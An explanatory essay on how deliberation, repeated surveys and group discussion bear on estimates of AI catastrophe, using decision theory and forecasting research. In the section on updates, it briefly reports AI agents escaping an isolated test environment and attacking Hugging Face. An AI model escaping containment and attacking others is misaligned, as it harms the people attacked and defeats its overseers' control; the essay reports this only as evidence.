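# Does deliberation over time change expert and public estimates of AI risk?

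## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and what it means to deliberate on them

A probability of AI catastrophe, often informally called p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Scientists, forecasters, executives and members of the public have given very different estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of advanced AI, lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

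When estimates differ this widely, the obvious advice is to think longer before answering. Deliberation is the sustained weighing of reasons, alone or with others, before a person gives or revises a judgement. Since 2022, researchers have run tournaments, long debates, public events and repeated surveys that bear on how deliberation affects estimates of AI risk. Their results are easy to misread because "catastrophe" can mean several different outcomes, and because several different things can happen to a person in the extra time.

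### What a stated probability is

An estimate is the probability a person states for a defined AI outcome by a defined date. If a weather forecaster often gives a 30% chance of rain, anyone can check her forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction happens at most once and would leave no one alive to record it. A researcher who answers "5%" is therefore reporting a degree of belief. She is about as confident that the catastrophe will happen as she would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of twenty.

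People can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe without being confident in their estimate. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

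Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and predictions of doom are not. Her objection has merit and matters here, because an experimenter can watch someone move from 5% to 8% after a month of argument but cannot check whether 8% was nearer the truth. Still, the estimates have some content. Someone at 5% and someone at 0.01% have reason to support very different amounts of spending on prevention, and either person's estimates can be checked for consistency. For example, extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100.

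A group's estimate can differ greatly depending on whether it is summarized by the median or the mean. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published in six leading AI venues. On their main question about extinction or something comparably bad, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

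### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means that every human being dies. Existential catastrophe covers extinction as well as the permanent collapse or disempowerment of humanity. Disempowerment, the hardest of these to define, means that people go on living, perhaps comfortably, but have permanently lost control over their future.

The wider outcome includes the narrower one, so its probability must be at least as high, and some people put it much higher. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and related risks, asked attendees for the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count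 a world as disempowered if considered human preferences still shaped it. These two respondents could give different probabilities even if they expected the same future.

Some studies ask about mass death instead. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how well people predict. The survey asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Estimates again depend on the threshold. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median of 2.13% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction.

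People who cite these estimates tend to drop the exact definition of the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4% from the 2023 researcher survey as the risk of extinction within 100 years, but Grace and colleagues had asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

### The date and the condition

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of the personal estimates of AI risk that researchers made public in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

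The figures do not support ranking the three from calmest to most alarmed. If the risk were a steady 10% per decade, a crude assumption that makes the calculation easy, the total risk over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. A person could therefore hold both Hubinger's view and Irving's.

Williams's figure needs a different correction, because it applies only if a condition holds. Write C for the catastrophe and N for a world with no regulation and no slowdown. Then

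P(C) = P(C given N) × P(N) + P(C given not N) × P(not N).

If he gave N a 50% chance and put the risk at 10% if N did not hold (both numbers are invented for illustration), his overall estimate would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Conditions can matter just as much when estimates are low. Superforecasters in 2022 more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

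A distant date seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to answer their question with a limit of 100 years or with no limit. The median estimate was 5% in both groups, and the mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it. Perhaps most respondents thought that a catastrophe, if it came at all, would come within 100 years, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date.

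### What more time can bring

An update is a change in a person's estimate when they are asked the same question again. For example, a hypothetical civil servant might answer 4% on 1 July 2026 and 10% on 30 September. The two answers alone don't show what caused the change.

Over the summer she reviewed her reasoning and found a step she had never examined. She also argued about AI with a colleague who worries more than she does. In July, during a security test, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to the investigation summarised in SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

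Over the three months, she thought more about the evidence she already had, heard a colleague's arguments, and learned of new events. Any one of these could have raised her estimate by six percentage points. A combination could have too. For example, the colleague's arguments could have raised it by ten points and her own further thinking lowered it by four. We can't tell which happened from her two estimates alone, because they would be the same in every case.

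Whether to recommend deliberation depends on which of these changed her estimate. If it was her own thinking, time to think would have changed her answer even without any news that summer. If it was her colleague, a more sceptical colleague might have moved her estimate the other way. If it was the attack on Hugging Face, she might have reached 10% by reading the newspaper, with little or no deliberation.

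Population figures are harder still to interpret. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares Americans in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same events, so events alone cannot explain why concern rose only among liberals. The two groups may have heard different arguments about those events or trusted different sources. Some people may also have changed how they identify politically.

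### Ways of deliberating

The simplest format is solitary reflection, in which one person reconsiders their first answer alone. In its pure form this adds only thought, but hardly anyone practises it that way, since even reading a book introduces someone else's arguments.

In a Delphi exercise, participants give anonymous estimates over several rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them how the group answered. Anonymity makes it easier to change one's mind without losing face, or to keep disagreeing with a senior colleague. A forecasting tournament adds competition. Participants give probabilities for many questions, usually explain and revise them, and earn rewards for accuracy, or for a substitute measure when the outcome will not be known in time. FRI's 2022 tournament brought superforecasters together with domain experts, whom FRI had recruited for their knowledge of a risk,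 regardless of their forecasting record.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, moderated small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again.

All of these except solitary reflection are designed to expose participants to other people's arguments. Those that run for weeks or months also expose participants to outside events, whether or not the organisers want this.

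### Where different groups start

The 2023 researcher survey is part of a series that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the newest round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The closest thing to a starting estimate for the general public is a poll that the firm Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026, which Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarises.

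| When asked | Who answered | Number | Outcome in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 (history) | Superforecasters | 80 in the tournament | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| June–October 2022 (history) | Domain experts on AI | Part of a group of 89 experts | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Autumn 2023 (history) | AI researchers | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI advances, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
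| December 2024 (latest round) | AI researchers | Part of a group of 1,489 across three wordings | As in 2023 (this wording alone) | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | US adults | 2,064 | AI destroying humanity, no date | 17% "almost certainly", 20% "significant" risk, 26% "moderate" risk |

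The rows marked as history record what people thought before most of today's AI systems existed. The forecasters of 2022 made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Even the newest researcher figures were more than 18 months old when they appeared. Portfolio adds that the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The rise in the researchers' median from 5% to 10% comes from comparing two samples, so it does not show how many individuals changed their estimates.

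The safety leaders' median is some 65 times that of the superforecasters, but this gap may reflect differences other than how long each group has thought about AI risk. The leaders answered a wider question, which included disempowerment and did not mention AI, and they answered it more than three years later. Most of them had already concluded that these risks deserve a career, and the 59 are only those who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Critics pointed out that the meeting draws heavily on one cluster of opinion and that some attendees had read its briefing memos before responding, though the organisers thought that many had probably answered before reading them. Even within this group, the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

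Estimates can differ widely even when the questions are worded almost identically. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a Harvard University study that asked an audience an adapted version of a question put to researchers in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The authors give several likely reasons for the gap: the audience had chosen to attend, it was a different population, the question now included the word "unimpeded", people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the earlier survey.

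The public polls are the only entries in the table that contain no probabilities. Politico's top three categories add up to 63%, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's gloss that this share of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". A researcher who puts the probability at 5% could say the same. Respondents were not told where "moderate" ends and "significant" begins, so two people with the same estimate may have chosen different answers. Public First also asked the question in five other countries. Irtafax, a Ukrainian-language news site, reports that the combined share for the top three categories ranged from 55% to 65% across the six countries, with an average of 12% choosing near-certain destruction.

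Other polls from the same autumn measured concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern depends on both how likely a thing seems and how bad it would be, so a person who puts the risk at 1% might reasonably be very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is a much less severe outcome than extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy someone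 could support whether they put the risk at 2% or 60%.

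## Deciding whether to advise people to wait before judging

The civil servant in the earlier example, whose estimate rose to 10% over the summer, must now decide whether to recommend a precaution against an AI catastrophe. A colleague tells her to think for a few more months first. Waiting helps only if it might change her recommendation, and the danger may grow in the meantime.

### A decision with and without deliberation

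Suppose the precaution costs 3 and averts a loss of 50. Without it, her expected loss is 10% of 50, or 5. That is more than 3, so if she decides today she should recommend the precaution. Her break-even estimate is 3/50, or 6%, and the precaution is worth its cost only above that.

Now suppose that deliberation would move her estimate to 2% (with a chance of 2/3) or to 26% (with a chance of 1/3). At 2% she would skip the precaution and expect to lose 1. At 26% skipping it would cost her 13 in expectation, so she would pay the 3. Seen from today, the expected cost of deciding afterwards is

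2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 ≈ 1.67.

Deciding today costs 3. Deliberation therefore saves about 1.33, and waiting pays only if the delay itself costs less than that.

The saving comes entirely from the chance that she will drop a precaution she would otherwise have bought. If deliberation could only move her estimate to 8% or 14%, it would save nothing, because she would buy the precaution either way. It would also save nothing if the loss were 500 instead of 50, because the break-even estimate would fall to 0.6% and she should buy the precaution whether her estimate is 2% or 26%. So people who regard an AI catastrophe as an enormous loss may not need to deliberate before they take cheap precautions. They have more reason to deliberate about expensive ones, such as halting AI development for years.

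Waiting is riskier if she might lose the chance to act while she thinks. In this example, that would hurt her only in the 26% case, where she would face an expected loss of 13 instead of paying 3. If q is the chance of being too late in that case, waiting adds an expected loss of 1/3 × q × 10, which cancels the saving once q reaches 40%. That margin may be less generous than it looks, because fast progress in AI could both raise the risk and shorten the time for a response, so she may be most likely to run out of time when the danger is greatest.

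### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general result behind this example, that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Expected utility is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a person should collect more evidence if her probability is already correct relative to the evidence she has.

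Imagine that she can choose an act now, or first learn the answer to some question and then choose. If she chooses now, she must pick a single act to cover every possible answer. If she learns first, she can pick the best act for the answer she gets. On average, the best act for each answer must do at least as well as one act for all of them. Writing E for the possible answers, A for the acts and EU for expected utility,

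Σ P(E) × max EU(A given E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A given E).

The sums are over the answers, and each maximum is over the acts. The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the answer, as when deliberation could only lead to an estimate of 8% or 14%.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. As *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out, learning the answer must not change what the acts are worth, and the person must update her beliefs and choose rationally. Someone deciding between a crime novel and a biography can read a plot summary of the novel for free, but the summary will spoil the novel. In another of the essay's cases, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person will pick if nobody advises her, and puts a dollar in that box. Without advice, she can expect to win the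 dollar. If she reads a tip that is 90% reliable, she will follow it, and her expected winnings will fall to 90 cents.

Wheeler describes the standard defence of the theorem, which is that learning has an overlooked downside in the apparent exceptions. This may save it, but makes the theorem less useful as a reason for telling people to wait, because deliberation in public life usually has such downsides. For example, if a government announces a year-long review of AI rules, companies learn that they probably have a year without new ones.

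The theorem also assumes that people hold exact probabilities. A person who says only that the risk is "somewhere between 1% and 20%" has imprecise beliefs, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to such beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how to decide with them. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that even a rational person's inquiry can be biased, in which case gathering free evidence may be a mistake. Good's theorem therefore can't justify recommending deliberation for every person and every decision, although these objections don't show that deliberation usually does harm.

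### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Economists have a separate argument for waiting when a choice cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Once the land is built on, the wilderness can't be restored, even if it turns out to have been more valuable. A developer who waits can still build next year. The OECD uses their term, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, the choice is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn.

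Suppose a company could release an AI system that it could never recall. Release would bring a gain of 3 and a 4% risk of losing 50, so a simple calculation favours it, with an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose also that a year of study would revise the risk estimate to either 1% (with probability 3/4) or 13% (with probability 1/4). At 1%, the company would release the system, for an expected value of 2.5. At 13%, it would not release it and would gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 3/4 × 2.5, or about 1.9, minus whatever the company loses by starting a year later, compared with 1 for releasing now.

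In this case the option to wait favours caution. In the civil servant's case it favoured delaying a precaution, because she could not recover the 3 once she had spent it. Both uses of the argument are legitimate because, as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. An adviser therefore has to ask which step is harder to undo, since doing nothing does not always keep the options open.

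The civil servant's answer changes if she can take the precaution now and withdraw it later. Suppose only 0.5 of the cost falls due while she deliberates, and she can cancel the other 2.5. If her estimate falls to 2%, she cancels, having paid 0.5, and expects to lose 1 from the remaining risk. If it rises to 26%, she keeps the precaution and pays 3 in all. The expected cost is

2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.

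This is better than committing permanently today, which costs 3. It is also better than waiting unprotected if the delay would cost more than about 0.33, compared with 1.33 if the commitment were permanent. With a full refund, acting now would cost 1.67 and waiting could never be better. She has as much reason to deliberate as before, but much less reason to leave the precaution until afterwards. However, the promise to withdraw may not be kept, because officials often find it hard to close a programme once people's jobs depend on it. Anyone who doubts that a precaution will end should count more of its cost as permanent.

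Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI risk does arrive this way, for instance when researchers examine existing systems, but other information may come only from building and testing new ones. If so, pausing development would also stop some of the learning that was supposed to justify the pause.

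### Expecting to change one's mind

The civil servant's two possible later estimates average out to her present one: 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 26% = 10%. This had to be so. Let C be the catastrophe, and let E stand for the different things she might learn, exactly one of which will turn out to be true. By the rules of probability,

P(C) = Σ P(C given E) × P(E).

If she responds to evidence as probability theory prescribes, then P(C given E) is the estimate she will have after learning E. The right side is therefore the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her present estimate should equal that average, which is called the martingale property. If she expects her estimate to average 15% after reflection, it should already be 15%, not 10%.

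The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that unworried people became much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new model came out, even if they had expected models to improve. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. Before seeing it, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall estimate is 18%. But if she would put the risk at 50% once she saw such a model, and she trusts that reaction, her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

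Carlsmith explains that people can follow the rule and still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. A small chance of a large fall in confidence offsets the small rise they expect. Similarly, the civil servant is twice as likely to become less worried as more worried.

Some people with low estimates should even expect their worry to rise. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill him. He therefore puts his risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. He will probably see no sign, and his estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, a person who thinks that very powerful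 AI is likely, but probably safe, can expect to worry somewhat more as it gets closer.

A person's present estimate should equal the average of her possible future estimates, which limits how likely she can think a large increase is. Suppose there is a chance q that her estimate will grow to x times its present value p. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be q × x × p, so q cannot be more than 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith considers an estimate of one in five million, which the philosopher David Thorstad once gave and later called too generous. A person who holds it should see at most a 0.01% chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

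People can wait for new evidence about AI risk, but their estimates should already allow for the chance that it will appear. This undermines a common reason for postponing worry. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk below 0.1% and says he will take it seriously once a leading scientific journal publishes the case for it. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would raise his estimate above 1%, his estimate should already be above 0.1%.

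Carlsmith thinks that he broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such AI arrived. He soon realised that he expected to be far more worried than that once such AI existed, and more than doubled his estimate. Doubling an estimate doesn't necessarily break the rule, which allows up to a 50% chance of doing so, and Carlsmith leaves open whether new evidence justified his change. He advises people who find that an old estimate was simply too low to admit the mistake and adopt the better number, rather than hold back for the sake of consistency. One case can't show how often people break the rule, so researchers need repeated estimates from many people.

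### When to trust one's later self

The derivation assumed that she would respond well to the evidence. Bas van Fraassen proposed a more demanding rule in 1984, the principle of Reflection, which treats a person's later self as an expert:

P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r.

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, someone who learns today that her estimate will be 26% next month should adopt that estimate now. Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who violates it can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Most philosophers nonetheless find Reflection implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, because a person may know that misleading evidence will shape her future beliefs. Van Fraassen (1995) answered critics whose examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would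 impair his judgement.

In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) works out when the principle holds. A person should obey it if she is certain that her later self will have learned only true things and updated on them correctly. Otherwise she should subtract the amount by which she expects her later self to overshoot. In one of the paper's examples, an eloquent magician can convince you that he knows how a coin landed, and you are now 90% sure that he really will know. If he says heads, you will become certain of heads, but your current beliefs support only 95% confidence, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10% for a lucky guess. You should therefore subtract five percentage points from your later confidence.

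The correction matters for deliberation about AI because a good speaker can be persuasive whether or not the argument is sound. Briggs also imagines an agnostic who is considering a doctoral programme whose professors all think it acceptable to choose one's beliefs, and who expects to leave it believing in God. That expectation gives her a reason to believe now if she thinks the programme would teach her to notice evidence she had been missing, but not if she thinks it would corrupt her standards of evidence. Someone considering a fellowship among people who all fear AI, or who all dismiss that fear, faces the same question. If she expects to leave with a risk estimate of 30%, and thinks social pressure would account for 10 points of it, her prediction supports an estimate of 20% now.

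Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous airline passenger who knows that a crash will seem more likely to him once he is on board. The passenger should not let that change his estimate now. On AI, though, Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He adds that people who would defer to their later selves if they became more frightened should also defer if they became less frightened.

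### Learning by thinking alone

A deeper objection to using these results to judge deliberation is that they describe how someone should respond to new evidence, and a person who sits down to think may receive none. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing by thinking, because she would already have drawn every conclusion from what she knew, but real people do gain. Someone asked whether 1,003 is a prime number might reasonably say 50%, then find after a few minutes of division that it is 17 × 59. She has learned something without new evidence, and by the strict rules of probability her 50% was wrong from the start. Spohn (2023) accepts this limit and restricts his treatment of Reflection to empirical matters, because he thinks formal ones need different methods.

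One reply is to treat the result of thinking as something yet to be discovered. Before she starts dividing, she can expect to end up at either 0% or 100%, with equal chances, which average to 50%. She can still use the martingale property as a guide, even though her starting estimate was not strictly coherent. Similarly, someone who has heard a summary of an argument about AI but has not checked its steps can ask how likely she is to find a flaw and what her estimate would be in each case. If she thinks she would probably find the argument sound and become much more worried, she can raise her estimate part of the way now.

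The reply works less well when she can't foresee what she might think of. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. By the 1/x rule this is a spectacular error, but she only gave two careless answers to a silly question. Her first number wasn't based on a full set of expectations about what she would think next. The chance of an AI catastrophe deserves more care, but a quick first estimate of it may also be based on very little. People who have barely thought about AI should therefore feel free to change their estimates a lot.

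Carlsmith also reports that his own worry varies from day to day, and relays Grace's suggestion that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, there is a modest case for taking time even when no new information is coming, because someone who answers on several days will probably draw on more of what she already knows than someone who answers once.

### Suspending judgement, giving a number and postponing action

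"Don't judge yet" can mean several things. The philosopher Jane Friedman has argued that to suspend judgement is to treat a question as open and keep inquiring into it, which is more than having no belief. A person who has never heard of AI risk has no belief about it, but she hasn't suspended judgement.

This is compatible with having a provisional probability, which a person uses for now and expects to revise. The civil servant can say 10% and keep reading. Someone else can put the chance that a fair coin will land heads at exactly 50% and have nothing left to investigate. So how close a person's probability is to 50% doesn't show whether they have an open mind.

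Postponing action is different from postponing judgment. She can take the precaution on a provisional estimate of 10% while regarding the question as wide open, much as people insure their houses without deciding whether there will be a fire. But if she declines to judge, she still has to choose whether to take the precaution. Someone who shares Heidy Khlaaf's doubts about predictions of doom may refuse to name any probability. If he then doesn't take the precaution, he does the same thing as a person whose estimate is below 6%, and he is just as exposed if the catastrophe comes.

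Advisers who tell people to wait should say whether they mean keeping an open mind, withholding a numerical estimate, or postponing action. The first has almost no downside. The second leaves no first estimate, so nobody can tell later whether deliberation changed anything. The third can do a lot of harm, and it needs the kind of calculation that the civil servant made.

### Disagreement among peers

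One reason to wait is that capable people disagree. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. According to the conciliatory view, each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. Defenders of the steadfast view, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that the right belief depends on what the evidence supports, so a friend who did the sum correctly may keep her answer.

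If the conciliatory view is right, someone who deliberates gets much of the benefit from learning the other person's estimate, which takes a minute. If the steadfast view is right, she should change her own estimate little on that basis alone, and she needs time to find out who made the mistake.

People who agree to split the difference still have to choose how to average their estimates. Suppose one peer is at 1% and another at 25%. The ordinary average is 13%. If they instead average their log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale that gives more weight to differences between small probabilities), they get about 5.5%. If the precaution is worth buying only above 6%, they would buy it using the ordinary average but not using log odds.

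More discussion may not resolve disagreements about AI risk. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from identical prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) note that sceptics doubt whether this applies to real disputes, especially since people rarely start from identical priors. They also note that disagreements often persist after everyone has had a full briefing and a chance to deliberate together. It would therefore be unwise to postpone a decision about AI until the experts agree. It is also unclear who counts as a peer, since a forecaster with an excellent record and a researcher who builds AI systems are good at different things.

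### Who benefits from the default

People seldom tell someone to think for another six months before accepting the conventional view. They save that advice for contested questions, and often for the person who wants something to change. Waiting then favours whatever happens by default, so the same advice can help either side, depending on who receives it. If a legislature waits to regulate AI, companies keep building it under the existing rules. If a company waits to release a model, the model stays unreleased.

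The problem grows when many people can each demand a delay. Bostrom and colleagues showed that if any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member will act too often. They point out that the same mathematics applies when any member can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In their model, each person judges a proposal's value with a random error of typical size 1. If five people each have a veto over a proposal whose true value is +1, at least one will wrongly think it harmful about 58% of the time. A rule that everyone must feel ready before a group acts would block many good precautions and many good releases of new technology, even if everyone acted in good faith.

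An adviser can honestly recommend deliberation mainly on contested questions, because these are often the ones where further thought could move a person's estimate across the break-even point. Deliberation is of no use when no argument would change the decision. But this reasoning applies whichever way the person is leaning. An adviser who would tell the civil servant to wait when her estimate is 10% and she favours the precaution should be willing to say the same when it is 4% and she would go without it. The adviser should also say what will happen in the meantime and when the waiting will end, because a delay with no end date is in practice a decision for the default.

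## Designing a deliberation and measuring whether estimates changed

The organiser of a deliberation about AI risk has to choose what the participants will do, how to word the question, and whom to compare them with. Nobody can check which format brings people closer to the truth about an AI catastrophe, so researchers compare formats on questions whose answers they know or soon will, such as the date of a historical event or the result of an election. Their findings are a useful guide, but a format that makes those answers more accurate may not do the same for estimates of something that has never happened.

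### Asking the same person twice

The simplest format is to ask people the same question again. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Without warning, they then asked half the participants for a second, different guess immediately, and the other half three weeks later. According to Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008), the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was 6.5% for immediate second guesses and 16% after three weeks. Vul and Pashler calculated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else, and a delayed one about a third.

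The benefit came from averaging, so an organiser who keeps only the estimates people give after reflection would miss it. Gaertig and Simmons describe a common explanation in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*: each guess is a random draw from the range of guesses a person might make. In their example, Sally has to estimate a percentage whose true value is 55%. She is right on average, but might say 55% once and 45% another time. Averaging cancels some of this random error, but not a mistake she makes every time. Someone who misunderstands how AI systems work will probably still misunderstand them three weeks later.

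Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make a second guess more useful. According to MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009), they asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events. Some students had to imagine that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to give a second answer. Averaging their two answers improved accuracy by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for students who simply answered twice. The Psychologist adds that 72% of those who used the technique benefited. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the instructions had mainly stopped people from repeating their first answer. When they used a measure of accuracy that was unaffected by how often people repeated an answer, the difference between the groups disappeared.

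Herzog and Hertwig also told students to consider whether their first answer was too high or too low. That may be bad advice. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes several experiments in which people who considered this question made more extreme second guesses, which were less likely to move in the right direction. The same happened when participants predicted the share prices of ten well-known companies two weeks ahead.

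Extreme second guesses reduce accuracy most when the truth lies near one end of the scale. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* reports that people who answered a second time from the viewpoint of someone who disagreed with them did worse when estimating the percentage of American adults who own a cell phone (95%). A person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 2% has the same problem at the other end. If she imagines being wrong, she can lower her estimate by at most two percentage points but can raise it by up to 98. If her second answer is 20%, the ordinary average is 11%, and averaging in log odds gives about 6.7%. Playing devil's advocate could therefore raise low estimates simply because there is more room above them.

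### Talking in groups

If another person's guess is more useful than one's own second guess, it makes sense to let people talk. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Audience members first answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, on their own. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, agreed on an answer where they could, and answered alone again. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers.

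The groups worked separately, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others before the researchers averaged the answers. An organiser with 50 participants should therefore prefer ten groups of five to one group of 50.

In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi exercises, in which participants make repeated anonymous estimates. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate five times, less accurate once and equally accurate twice. These tallies don't show how large the gains were, and many of the studies used students and general-knowledge questions.

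The best evidence on forecasting teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the early 2010s. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams, and in the first year the teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). Team members could learn within months which colleagues tended to be right, which forecasters of human extinction cannot do. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome.

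Discussion can also make people's views more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. Each group contained people from only one city. After talking, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within each group agreed more than before.

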